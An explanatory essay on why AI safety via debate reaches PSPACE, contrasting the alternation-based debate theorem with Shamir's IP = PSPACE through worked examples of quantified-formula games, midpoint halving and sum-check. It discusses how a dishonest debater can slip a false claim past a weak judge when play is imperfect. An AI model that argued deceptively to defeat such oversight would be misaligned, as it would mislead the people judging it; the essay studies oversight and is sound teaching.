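# Alternation and interaction in the claim that AI debate reaches PSPACE

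## Two theorems about PSPACE and how they come to be confused

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, put it forward in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, so each AI gains by exposing the other's errors.

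The running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point beforehand, and needs to assess only the line of argument that the two opponents chose, rather than every possible destination. Developers would train the AIs by having them play this game against each other many times, and after training a user could take the opening answer without running the debate. Whether the method works depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

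Irving and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of the game with optimal play, a debate before a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE. An older and much better-known theorem, IP = PSPACE, concerns the same class and also has a weak party checking the claims of a strong one. The two theorems are easy to confuse, and telling them apart takes a little complexity theory.

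### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. It deals mostly with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about any input from an infinite set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* introduces the idea with the example "Is this number prime?"

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n. Testing whether a number is prime belongs to P because some algorithms do it in time polynomial in the number of digits, which is the length of the input. Trial division is not one of them, since it can take around 10^(n/2) steps on a number of n digits.

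NP is the class of problems whose yes answers come with a short piece of evidence, a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow offers an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy, as it has only 44,850 pairs. Finding the list is another matter, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. (Strictly, the NP problem takes the size of the group as part of its input.)

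PSPACE is the class of decision problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation runs. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, such as deciding whether there are at least k primes below 2^100. A computer can test the candidates one at a time, keeping a running total of the primes and reusing the rest of its memory for each test. The total never needs more than about a hundred bits. But the loop runs through some 10^30 numbers, and even the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits.

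Each of these classes contains the one before it. A problem in P needs no witness, and for a problem in NP a machine can try every possible witness in turn, wiping its memory after each. Nobody has proved that the classes differ. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that P versus NP was still unresolved. A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he had discussed Anthropic's proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and noted that it leaves open whether the solutions of NP problems can be counted in polynomial time. Such counting needs only polynomial memory, and nobody has yet ruled out even P = PSPACE. If P = PSPACE, both theorems about PSPACE would lose their point, because the weak party could work out the answer alone. Most theorists believe that P ≠ PSPACE, and that PSPACE lies far beyond what any polynomial-time procedure can decide without help.

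### Quantified formulas and alternation

Every problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. The formula's variables take the values true and false, and it begins with a quantifier for each variable, either "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀), in a fixed order. Because every variable has a quantifier, the whole formula is either true or false.

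The order matters. Take the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y), which holds exactly when x and y have different values. The course page *PSPACE-Complete Problems* compares two ways of quantifying it:

- ∀x ∃y: for every x there is a y that differs from it. This is true. If x is true, choose y false, and if x is false, choose y true.
- ∃y ∀x: there is a single y that differs from every x. This is false, because x can take either value and one of them will match y.

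The same thing can be described as a game, which Goldberg (2022) calls the formula game in *Computational Complexity*, a set of Oxford lecture slides. One player picks the values of the "there exists" variables and wants the formula to be true, while the other picks the values of the "for all" variables and wants it to be false. They move in the order of the quantifiers, each seeing the earlier moves. With ∀x ∃y, the player who wants the formula to be true moves second and wins by choosing the opposite of the opponent's choice. With ∃y ∀x, that player must move first and loses. In general, a quantified formula is true exactly when the player who wants it to be true can win however the opponent plays.

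Alternation is this switching between "there exists" and "for all", or equivalently between the moves of two opposed players. It involves no chance. It matters for debate because deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE, and that a polynomial-time translation turns any instance of any other problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes.

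### Judges, verifiers and provers

The judge of a debate is the person or procedure that decides who won. In the mathematical version, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the debate and outputs a single bit. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

The other theorem comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier runs in polynomial time and may flip coins and ask the prover questions. Interaction is the exchange of messages between them, and the basic case has only one prover.

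IP is the class of problems whose yes answers one such prover can prove. More exactly, a problem is in IP if some verifier meets two conditions. When the answer is yes, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. When the answer is no, no prover makes it accept with probability above 1/3, a condition called soundness. The exact fractions hardly matter, since repeating the exchange can make the probability of error as small as we like.

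A judge and a verifier are both weak procedures that assess claims made by stronger parties. The judge can stay silent until the end because each debater has an opponent with a strong incentive to attack its claims. A verifier facing a lone prover has no opponent to rely on, so it has to challenge the prover's claims with its own questions.

### The two statements

In the debate theorem, Irving and colleagues show that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. In optimal play, each player always makes a move that is best against the best replies. The proof turns the problem into a quantified formula, which the debaters play as a game. Irving and colleagues call the result DEBATE = PSPACE. The converse also holds, because a machine with polynomial memory can explore all possible debates one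 branch at a time and work out which side wins, so debates of this kind decide nothing outside PSPACE.

The result matters for AI safety because of how debate compares with simpler kinds of supervision. A polynomial-time judge who answers questions directly can decide problems in P. If the judge instead checks an answer and a supporting argument from a single AI, the judge can decide problems in NP. With an opposing AI and enough turns, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. Their point is that, in principle, the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system.

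The second theorem, which Adi Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992), is that a polynomial-time verifier using both randomness and interaction can check proofs for exactly the problems in PSPACE. His proof also deals with quantified formulas, but it replaces the formula with a polynomial over a finite field (a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division), and the verifier tests the prover's claims about that polynomial at random points.

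| | Debate theorem | IP = PSPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted parties | Two opposed debaters | One prover |
| Weak party | Polynomial-time judge, no coins | Polynomial-time verifier with coins |
| Assumption about behaviour | Optimal play | None when the claim is false |
| Guarantee | The side that is right wins | A false claim passes with small probability at most |
| Main device of the proof | A quantified formula played as a game | Polynomials tested at random points |

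The claim that debate reaches PSPACE depends heavily on the assumption of optimal play. A debater on the right side of the question has a strategy that wins against anything the opponent tries, but one of the debaters has to take that side and find the strategy. The judge does not know in advance which debater is on the right side.

### Where the confusion lies

A reader could easily merge the two theorems because both arrive at the same class, PSPACE, and in both a polynomial-time party reaches far beyond its own abilities by listening to parties of unlimited power over polynomially many rounds. Barrington and Maciel (2000) write in *Lecture 14*, for an undergraduate summer course, that "surprisingly", interactive proofs with a randomized opponent, Bob, have the same power as alternating games with a clever Bob. This is surprising because a clever opponent can look for the one challenge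 that exposes a lie, while a randomized one chooses challenges by flipping coins. It took a new idea to show that random challenges could do as well.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes debate as "a model of interactive proofs". *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "deterministic interactive proof model" with two competing provers, but it defines the model using alternating quantifiers and a verifier that flips no coins. The earlier *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has a theorem about a debate protocol with "completeness" 3/5 and "soundness" 2/5, terms that come from interactive proofs.

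Another reason for the confusion is that Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, is famous. Chen and colleagues call it "celebrated", as do Guan, Kalai and colleagues in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). Both papers state the debate theorem as a separate result, and neither uses that word for it. Researchers also still use Shamir's theorem. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow relies on it to explain why every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently has an interactive proof. Someone with a general education in computer science who reads that debate "equals PSPACE" has probably met only one theorem of that form before, Shamir's.

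The confusion is to take IP = PSPACE, or the method of its proof, as the reason debate reaches PSPACE. The 2018 proof for debate relies on little more than the fact that quantified formulas are PSPACE-complete, which theorists knew in the 1970s, more than a decade before anyone defined an interactive proof. One can still correctly call debate an interactive proof, if the term is wide enough to cover two provers who oppose each other, and say that debate and single-prover proofs decide the same problems, those in PSPACE.

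Getting the reason wrong matters because each theorem has its own conditions. A reader who thinks debate has Shamir's guarantee will expect false claims to fail no matter how the AIs behave. The debate theorem doesn't guarantee this when neither AI argues for the truth, or when the one that does argues badly, and Chen and colleagues object to debate for this reason. Someone who thinks debate uses Shamir's method may wrongly dismiss the PSPACE claim, on the reasonable view that a person judging an argument does not evaluate polynomials over finite fields.

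The 2018 theorem does not settle the matter for every later proposal, however. Some protocols keep two debaters but add coin flips or polynomials, and others drop the second debater. Each may depend on the theorem about alternation, the theorem about interaction with a single prover, or some combination of the two, so readers have to check each protocol separately.

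## The 2018 debate theorem: two players and a quantified formula

Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in two sentences. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge H and a number of turns n, polynomial in the length of the question q, so that the answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ : H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

A debate with H as the judge then answers q. Alice argues for yes and makes the "there exists" statements, Bob argues for no and makes the "for all" statements, and Alice wins if H outputs 1. Irving and colleagues cite Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation for the existence of H and n.

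A short argument about games shows that a debate built from this expression has the right winner. Turning an arbitrary PSPACE problem into such an expression takes a cleverer argument, and nearly all of the theorem's power comes from that argument.

### Why the right player wins

We can assume, without losing anything important, that each statement is a single bit and that H's only job is to evaluate a logical formula after the players have set its variables. A 50-bit statement is equivalent to 50 consecutive variables with the same quantifier, and a standard translation turns any polynomial-time judge into a polynomial-length formula, with some extra "there exists" variables at the end.

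The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 19* say that a player has a forced win if they win when both sides play optimally. Working backwards from the end of the game proves that the "exists" player has a forced win exactly when the formula is true.

After the players have set some of the variables, what remains is a shorter quantified formula, which is itself either true or false. Alice can force a win whenever the remaining formula is true, and Bob can whenever it is false, for these reasons:

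- If no variables remain, the judge evaluates the formula. Alice wins if it comes out true and Bob wins if it comes out false.
- If the next variable is Alice's, a true formula means that at least one of her two choices leaves a true formula, and she makes that choice. A false formula means that both choices leave a false one, so she cannot avoid handing Bob a winning position.
- If the next variable is Bob's, a true formula means that both of his choices leave a true formula, so Alice is still winning whatever he does. A false formula means that at least one choice leaves a false one, and he makes it.

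So if the claim holds with k variables left, it also holds with k + 1, and therefore at the start of the game. This means that exactly one of the two players has a forced win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913 that every game of finite length has this property.

### A game with three moves

Take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z : (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

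Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, there are eight ways for the game to end:

| x | y | Formula if z = 0 | Formula if z = 1 | Who can force a win once x and y are set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | true | false | Alice |
| 1 | 0 | false | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | true | false | Alice |

Alice can win by opening with x = 1, which satisfies the first bracket. The other two brackets together require y and z to differ, and since she moves last, she can set z to the opposite of Bob's choice. If she opens with x = 0 instead, Bob replies with y = 0, and the first bracket fails whatever she chooses for z. So the formula is true, but Alice can still lose by playing badly.

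Moving "exists z" in front of "for all y" gives ∃x ∃z ∀y with the same three brackets. Alice must then choose z before Bob chooses y, and Bob sets y equal to z. The bracket (y or z) fails if both are 0, and (not y or not z) fails if both are 1. The formula is now false, although the table of endings has not changed. Three of the eight endings still favour Alice, but she can no longer force the game into one of them.

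No formula shaped like this example, however long, shows why anyone would need a debate. Rahman and Watson (2025) note in *Tractable Unordered 3-CNF Games* that when each bracket joins two terms, deciding who wins is complete for the class NL. NL lies inside P, so a polynomial-time judge could work out the winner alone. With three terms in each bracket, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Turning a computation into a game

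It remains to show that every problem in PSPACE can take the form of such a game. *Lecture Notes 7* (Bun, 2023) does this by having the players argue about a machine's run.

A configuration of a machine that solves some PSPACE problem is a snapshot of its internal state, the positions of its reading heads and the contents of its memory at one moment. If m bits are enough to write down a snapshot, there are at most 2^m of them. A machine that eventually halts never returns to an earlier snapshot, because it would then repeat itself forever. It therefore halts within 2^m steps. We can adjust the machine slightly so that it wipes its memory before it stops, which leaves only one accepting snapshot. The question then becomes whether the machine gets from its starting snapshot to the accepting one in at most 2^m steps.

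The judge doesn't have time to run the machine for that long, but can referee this game. Alice claims that the machine gets from configuration c to configuration d in t steps. She names a configuration e and says that the machine is in e at the halfway point. Bob picks the half he disputes, either c to e or e to d. That half becomes the new claim, covering t/2 steps, and Alice must name a configuration for its midpoint. When the claim has shrunk to a single step, the judge applies the machine's rule once and checks whether Alice is right.

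If Alice's claim is true, she can name the configuration that the machine passes through halfway. Both halves of the claim are then true, so whichever one Bob chooses is true. If she does this every round, the last single step is correct and she wins.

Suppose her claim that the machine gets from c to d in the stated time is false. Whatever e she names, at least one of the two halves, c to e or e to d, must be false, because if both were true, her original claim would be true too. Bob picks a false half every time, so the single step left at the end is also false.

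In a small example, numbers take the place of snapshots. Each step halves the number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 7, eight steps give 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13 and 40. Alice falsely claims that the eighth step gives 20.

1. She has to name the fourth value. The true one, 17, would leave the error in the second half, so she says 52, from which four steps really do lead to 20. Bob disputes the first half, from 7 to 52 in four steps.
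2. She has to name the value after two steps. She says 34, from which two steps really do lead to 52. Bob again disputes the first half, from 7 to 34 in two steps.
3. She has to name the value after one step, and correctly says 22. Bob disputes the remaining step, from 22 to 34.

The judge halves 22, gets 11, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could choose which half contained the error, but she could not remove it.

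Eight steps took three halvings, and a computation of 2^20 steps, a little over a million, takes 20. Since the machine runs for at most 2^m steps, m halvings are always enough. In each halving Alice writes m bits and Bob writes one, so the whole debate has polynomial length. The number of rounds has to grow with the question, because a debate with a fixed number of turns is only known to reach smaller classes.

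The judge never needs to hold the whole debate in mind. At each point, the current claim, the midpoint and Bob's choice are enough. Irving and colleagues similarly note that a judge who can follow only a few statements at a time still reaches all of PSPACE in theory, as long as the statements have polynomial size. They worry, though, that human judges working this way would make more mistakes.

### Writing the game as a formula

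The quantified formula comes almost directly from the game, but an obvious way of writing it fails. Let Rᵢ(c, d) stand for "the machine gets from c to d in at most 2^i steps". A natural definition is

Rᵢ(c, d) = ∃e : Rᵢ₋₁(c, e) and Rᵢ₋₁(e, d).

This is correct, but each level contains two copies of the level below. Twenty levels produce more than a million copies of the test for a single step, so the formula is about as long as the computation it describes. Bun avoids the doubling by adding a "for all":

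Rᵢ(c, d) = ∃e ∀(a, b) : if (a, b) is either (c, e) or (e, d), then Rᵢ₋₁(a, b).

Each level now contains one copy of the level below and adds a number of symbols roughly proportional to m, so the full formula for 2^m steps has length around m². At the bottom, R₀(a, b) is true when a and b are the same or b follows from a in one step, which a formula without quantifiers can express. In the game, Bob chooses a half by naming the pair (a, b). If he names a pair that is neither half, the "if" condition fails and he loses.

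If Alice had to defend both halves of every claim, the work would double at each level. With alternation, she defends only the half that Bob attacks, so a polynomial-length exchange can replace an exponentially long computation.

### Where the proof comes from

The halving trick is older than the game. Savitch (1970), in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, used it to prove that an ordinary machine can do the work of a machine that can guess if it gets the square of the memory. Computational Complexity's *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 18* (2003) proves the theorem in modern notation. The machine has no opponent and tries every possible midpoint itself, checking the first half and then the second half in the same memory.

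Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer used Savitch's technique to prove that deciding quantified formulas is PSPACE-complete. In *Beyond NP*, a retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow (2005) writes that the two had found a new way of looking at memory, though they "didn't realize it at the time."

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer worked out the general theory in *Alternation* (1981). They defined an alternating machine, which has two kinds of branching. The machine accepts at an existential branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch only if all of them do. To decide whether one configuration leads to another, it guesses a middle configuration at an existential branch and checks both halves of the path at a universal one.

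If the original machine uses memory S, the alternating machine needs time proportional to S², because there are about S levels of halving and writing down a configuration at each level takes about S steps. In the other direction, an ordinary machine can simulate alternating time T with memory proportional to T. A 2006 post on Computational Complexity summarizes this relationship as "Space is just alternating time." When S is a polynomial, S² is too, so alternating polynomial time is exactly PSPACE.

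Fortnow's retrospective contains the formal debate game, thirteen years before Irving and colleagues proposed debate for AI. To explain alternation, Fortnow describes two players who take turns writing bits for a polynomial number of steps, after which "a fixed polynomial-time computable judge" picks the winner. He notes that deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy is PSPACE-complete. Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AIs to play this game with a human judge.

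### Why debate cannot go beyond PSPACE

A machine with polynomial memory can determine which debater has a forced win by searching the game tree depth-first, following one line of play to its end before backing up to try the next.

At the end of a line of play, the machine runs the judge and records who won. It then backs up one move, tries the other moves available there and combines the results. A position where Alice moves is a win for her if at least one move leads to a win for her, while a position where Bob moves is a win for her only if every move does. Once the machine has computed a position's value, it can erase everything it wrote while exploring the moves that follow.

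This takes an enormous amount of time, because a formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10^90 endings. But at any moment the machine needs memory only for the line it is exploring, the results so far at each move on that line, and the judge's scratch work. For 300 variables, the line and the results take several hundred bits. Bun's version keeps a partly simplified formula at every level, so its memory grows in proportion to the number of variables times the length of the formula, which is still polynomial.

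The limit on the number of turns is essential. Fortnow gives the example of checkers on an N × N board, where deciding who wins would be PSPACE-complete if the number of moves had a polynomial limit. The actual rules set no such limit, and J. M. Robson showed in 1984 that without one the problem is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Irving and colleagues accordingly list "turn limited Go", not plain Go, among their examples of PSPACE problems.

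A debater can find an optimal move by running this same search before each turn. The search needs only polynomial memory, but it can take exponential time because it may visit exponentially many positions.

Irving and colleagues use the two directions of the proof to compare debate with amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano and others. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers each of these by the same process, and the person combines the answers. Irving and colleagues match debate to the description of PSPACE as "polynomial length adversarial games" and amplification to "polynomial depth recursion". The depth-first search is a recursion of this kind and visits the whole tree, while a debate between optimal players follows one path through it.

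### Counting primes and running simulations

Irving and colleagues' examples use halving directly, without translating the question into a formula. To settle how many primes there are below 2^n, Alice states the total and the number below the midpoint, and subtracting gives the number above it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob identifies one such half. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

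As a small example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She says that four are below 8, which is true, and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count, so Alice splits that range, claiming one prime from 8 to 11, which is also true, and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the count for 12 to 15, and Alice claims one prime in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15. Bob disputes the count for 14 to 15. Since 14 is plainly not prime, Alice has to claim that 15 is. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

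Counting the primes below 2^100 this way takes 100 rounds. The judge only adds and subtracts until the end, then tests whether one number of about 30 digits is prime. The same method settles a claim about the average of a large data set, but even for this simple statistic, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the size of the set. Irving and colleagues consider this a drawback, along with the need to describe the subsets in a way a person can understand.

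The paper's other main example is a simulation, for instance of a physical system, that has a polynomial-size state and runs for exponentially many steps. Alice gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. This is the midpoint game with a physical system in place of the machine.

Halving the run works only if the simulation is deterministic. Suppose the simulation includes 1,000 fair coin flips and Alice reports a run in which all of them came up heads. However often Bob halves the run, he ends up at a single flip that came up heads, which is plausible even though the whole run has a probability of 1 in 2^1000. If the question was what typically happens, Alice's answer is misleading, but the judge cannot find an error in it.

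The theorem still holds when the simulation is random, because the random choices can be fixed in advance and made part of the question. The simulation is then deterministic, so halving works again. Irving and colleagues doubt that practical AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated system is chaotic. They consider two other replies Bob could make, but leave the problem open. He could point to a measurable quantity that evolves implausibly, but they do not believe such a quantity always exists. He could also present a second plausible run that suggests a different answer, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a fair sample.

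### What the proof uses and what it asks of the debaters

This proof uses none of the special ingredients of Shamir's theorem. The judge flips no coins, so the same debate always has the same winner. Randomness has come up so far only in a simulation, where it was an obstacle. The word "polynomial" appears often, but only to describe limits on time, memory or length. The judge evaluates the formula with its variables set to true or false and never replaces it with an algebraic expression. The arithmetic in the prime example is ordinary addition and subtraction of whole numbers.

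A debater on the right side who follows the winning strategy wins with certainty, so there is no error probability, and repeating the debate would not make the result more reliable.

The proof instead relies heavily on skilled play, as the midpoint game shows. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about 2^20 steps. She can name the true midpoint each time, which leaves the error in the second half. Bob catches her every time if he knows which half is false, but if he chooses halves by flipping a coin, he catches her only by choosing the second half 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million.

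The debater defending the correct answer can win no matter how the opponent plays. To do so when the answer is yes, Alice has to know what the machine's memory looks like halfway through a computation that may run for 2^m steps, then a quarter or three quarters of the way through, and so on. When the answer is no, Bob has to tell a false half from a true one at every turn.

A debater can lose by making a single mistake. In the first round of the example with the halving and tripling rule, Bob could have mistakenly disputed the second half of Alice's claim, that four steps lead from 52 to 20. Because that half is true, Alice could have defended it to the end, and the judge would have accepted her false answer without making any error.

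Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes a judge who never errs. They write that no practical system can achieve optimal play, so approximately optimal play is what matters, and they suggest that adding randomness to the model might make such play possible to analyse. The theorem gives no guarantee for a debater who is very good but not perfect. If Alice always leaves exactly one half false, and Bob identifies it correctly 95% of the time, independently in each round, he gets through 20 rounds without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

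## The single-prover theorem: polynomials and random challenges

If Bob chooses halves at random in the midpoint game, Alice can put her error where he will almost never look. By Shamir's theorem, though, a verifier whose challenges are just random numbers can still check a single prover's claims about any problem in PSPACE. The proof replaces claims about whether a formula is true with claims about the values of a polynomial, where random questions are very likely to expose errors.

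### Four weeks in 1989

The first target was co-NP, a class of problems that do not all seem to be in NP. In these problems, a no answer has a short witness, but a yes answer may not. One example is whether Facebook has no group of 300 users who are all friends with one another. Listing such a group proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a short way to prove that the answer is yes. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists generally thought IP was not much larger than NP, and that the hardest problems in co-NP lay outside IP.

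On November 27, 1989, Noam Nisan emailed a draft showing that several provers, questioned separately, could prove the value of a matrix's permanent. The permanent is defined like the determinant, except that every term has a plus sign. Seinosuke Toda had recently shown that computing it is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, the class of problems expressible with a fixed number of alternating quantifiers. Fortnow, then a first-year assistant professor in Chicago, wondered whether one prover would be enough. In *Breaking Walls* (2009), he remembers his student Carsten Lund walking into his office to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work. The protocol did work, and Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan emailed out the joint result on December 13.

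The next question was whether one prover could reach all of PSPACE. László Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), guesses that more than a dozen people were working on it, knowing that the first email to announce a proof would end the race. Shamir emailed his announcement on December 26. Alexander Shen later simplified the proof, and most courses now teach a version of his proof.

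The protocol for the permanent already contains the main idea. For a matrix of 0s and 1s, the permanent counts the ways to pair off all the rows with all the columns, using only positions that hold a 1. It is also a weighted sum of the permanents of smaller matrices, each formed by deleting the first row and one column. A prover who states a wrong total must therefore state a wrong value for at least one smaller matrix. In a debate, Bob would point to that matrix, but with a single prover the verifier doesn't know which one it is.

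Lund and colleagues found that the verifier can merge two doubtful claims into one, so it doesn't need to know which one is false. For two of the smaller matrices, C and D, the matrix C + x(D − C) equals C when x = 0 and D when x = 1. Its permanent is a polynomial in x whose degree is at most the number of rows. The verifier asks the prover for this polynomial. If the prover lied about either C or D, the prover's polynomial must also be wrong, since it has to match the earlier claims at 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so at a randomly drawn x the prover's polynomial almost certainly gives the wrong value. The verifier can then drop C and D and continue with the single matrix at that x.

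Repeated merging leaves one smaller matrix and a claim about it that is almost certainly false. The verifier expands that matrix in the same way, and repeats the process until it reaches a matrix with a single entry, which it can read itself. For an N × N matrix, Lund and colleagues do the arithmetic modulo a prime p larger than N!, and show that a false claim goes undetected with probability below N³/p. For a 10 × 10 matrix, this probability is less than one in 3,600.

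### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then found a way to apply the method directly to logical formulas, without going through permanents. It depends on arithmetization, which means replacing a formula by a polynomial that agrees with it whenever the variables are 0 or 1. The rules are short:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a and b" becomes ab.
- "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), because "a or b" is false only when a and b are both false.

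Take the formula (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z), which Alice and Bob have already played as a game. Its three brackets become x + y − xy, y + z − yz and 1 − yz, so the whole formula becomes

F(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz)(1 − yz).

Setting x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1 gives F = 1, and the formula is true for those values. F also has a value when x = 37, even though "x or y" has no meaning there. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, so F takes values in a finite field. The examples below use the prime 101, so they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

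Quantifiers follow the same rules. "For all y" means that the rest of the formula holds for both y = 0 and y = 1, so it becomes the product of the two values. "Exists z" means that the rest holds for z = 0 or z = 1, so it becomes the "or" of the two values.

For ∃x ∀y ∃z, we start with the innermost quantifier:

- When y = 0, F is 0 at z = 0 and x at z = 1, and the "or" of these is x.
- When y = 1, F is 1 at z = 0 and 0 at z = 1, and the "or" of these is 1.
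- "For all y" multiplies the two results and gives x.
- "Exists x" takes the "or" of 0 and 1, which is 1, so the formula is true.

In the other order, ∃x ∃z ∀y, we multiply over y first. F is xz at y = 0 and 1 − z at y = 1, so the product is xz(1 − z). This is 0 at both z = 0 and z = 1, so "exists z" gives 0 whatever x is, and so does "exists x". The formula is false, as Bob's winning strategy showed. But xz(1 − z) is not 0 everywhere, since it equals −4 at x = 2 and z = 2.

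With three variables, the verifier could do this alone. But each extra variable doubles the number of combinations of 0s and 1s, so for a long formula the verifier has to get the values from the prover and find a way to check them.

### One round of the sum-check method

The method is easiest to see with counting. If we add up F over all eight combinations of 0s and 1s, we get the number of combinations that make the formula true, which is three. Suppose the prover claims that there are four. A round goes as follows:

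1. The prover sends a polynomial g(x), and claims that it equals the sum of F(x, y, z) over the four combinations of y and z, with x left as a variable.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, and rejects if it doesn't.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r and computes g(r).
4. The new claim is that the sum of F(r, y, z) over y and z equals g(r).

The new claim has one fewer variable. After one round for each variable, none are left, and the verifier checks the last claim itself by evaluating F at its random values.

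The correct polynomial in the first round is 1 + x. A prover who claims 4 cannot send it, because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, which add to 3. The prover could instead send 1 + 2x, which passes the check because 1 + 3 = 4. But 1 + 2x and 1 + x agree only at x = 0, so unless the verifier draws 0, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round.

An honest prover sends the correct polynomial each time, so the verifier always accepts a true claim. A lying prover can win only if the verifier draws a point where the false polynomial and the correct one agree. The next claim is then true, and the prover can win by answering honestly from there on.

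The argument now depends on how many such points there can be. Two different polynomials of degree at most d have at most d of them, for the following reason.

The difference D of the two polynomials is not the zero polynomial, has degree at most d, and is 0 exactly where the two agree. If D(a) = 0, then dividing D by (X − a) leaves no remainder, so D(X) = (X − a)E(X), where E has degree one lower. At any other point b where D is 0, we have (b − a)E(b) = 0. Since b − a is not 0, E(b) = 0. So every remaining zero of D is a zero of E, and the same step applies to E. Each step accounts for one zero and lowers the degree by one. A nonzero constant has no zeros, so D has at most d zeros.

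The protocol does its arithmetic modulo a prime because the proof requires that a product be 0 only if one of its factors is 0. This holds modulo any prime but not modulo 6, where 2 × 3 = 0. The polynomial x² − x, for example, has degree two but four zeros modulo 6, at 0, 1, 3 and 4.

In each round, then, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/p, where p is the number of field elements. *Lecture Notes 22* adds this up over all the rounds to show that the verifier accepts a false count for an n-variable formula with probability at most dn/p. The same method proves that no group of 300 friends exists, since the prover only has to show that the number of such groups is 0.

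### A false claim from start to finish

With quantifiers, only the verifier's check changes. For "for all", the verifier multiplies g(0) and g(1), and for "exists", it takes their "or". Suppose the field has 101 elements and a prover claims that a false formula beginning ∃x ∃z ∀y has value 1 instead of 0.

1. **The variable x.** The correct polynomial is 0 for every x, and the "or" of 0 and 0 is not 1, so the prover cannot send it. The prover sends g(x) = x instead. Its values are 0 and 1, whose "or" is 1, so it passes. The verifier draws 37. The prover must now defend the claim that the rest of the formula has the value 37 when x = 37. The correct value is 0.
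2. **The variable z.** The correct polynomial is 37z(1 − z). The prover sends 37z, with values 0 and 37. Their "or" is 37, as claimed, so it passes. The verifier draws 58. Since 37 × 58 = 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25, the prover must now defend the value 25 for "for all y". The correct value is 90.
3. **The variable y.** The correct polynomial is 25 + 9y + 48y² + 63y³. Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 44, whose product is 90. The prover needs a product of 25, and sends 25 + 82y + 4y² + 92y³, whose values are 25 and 1. The verifier draws 10, where the prover's polynomial gives 22.

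No variables are left, so the verifier computes F(37, 10, 58) directly. It gets 43, not 22, and rejects.

The prover chose its last polynomial to agree with the correct one at 0, 2 and 3, and three points is the maximum for a false polynomial of degree three. In the first two rounds, the prover's polynomial and the correct one agreed only at 0. So this prover had a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each of the first two rounds and a 3 in 101 chance in the third, or about 5% in total.

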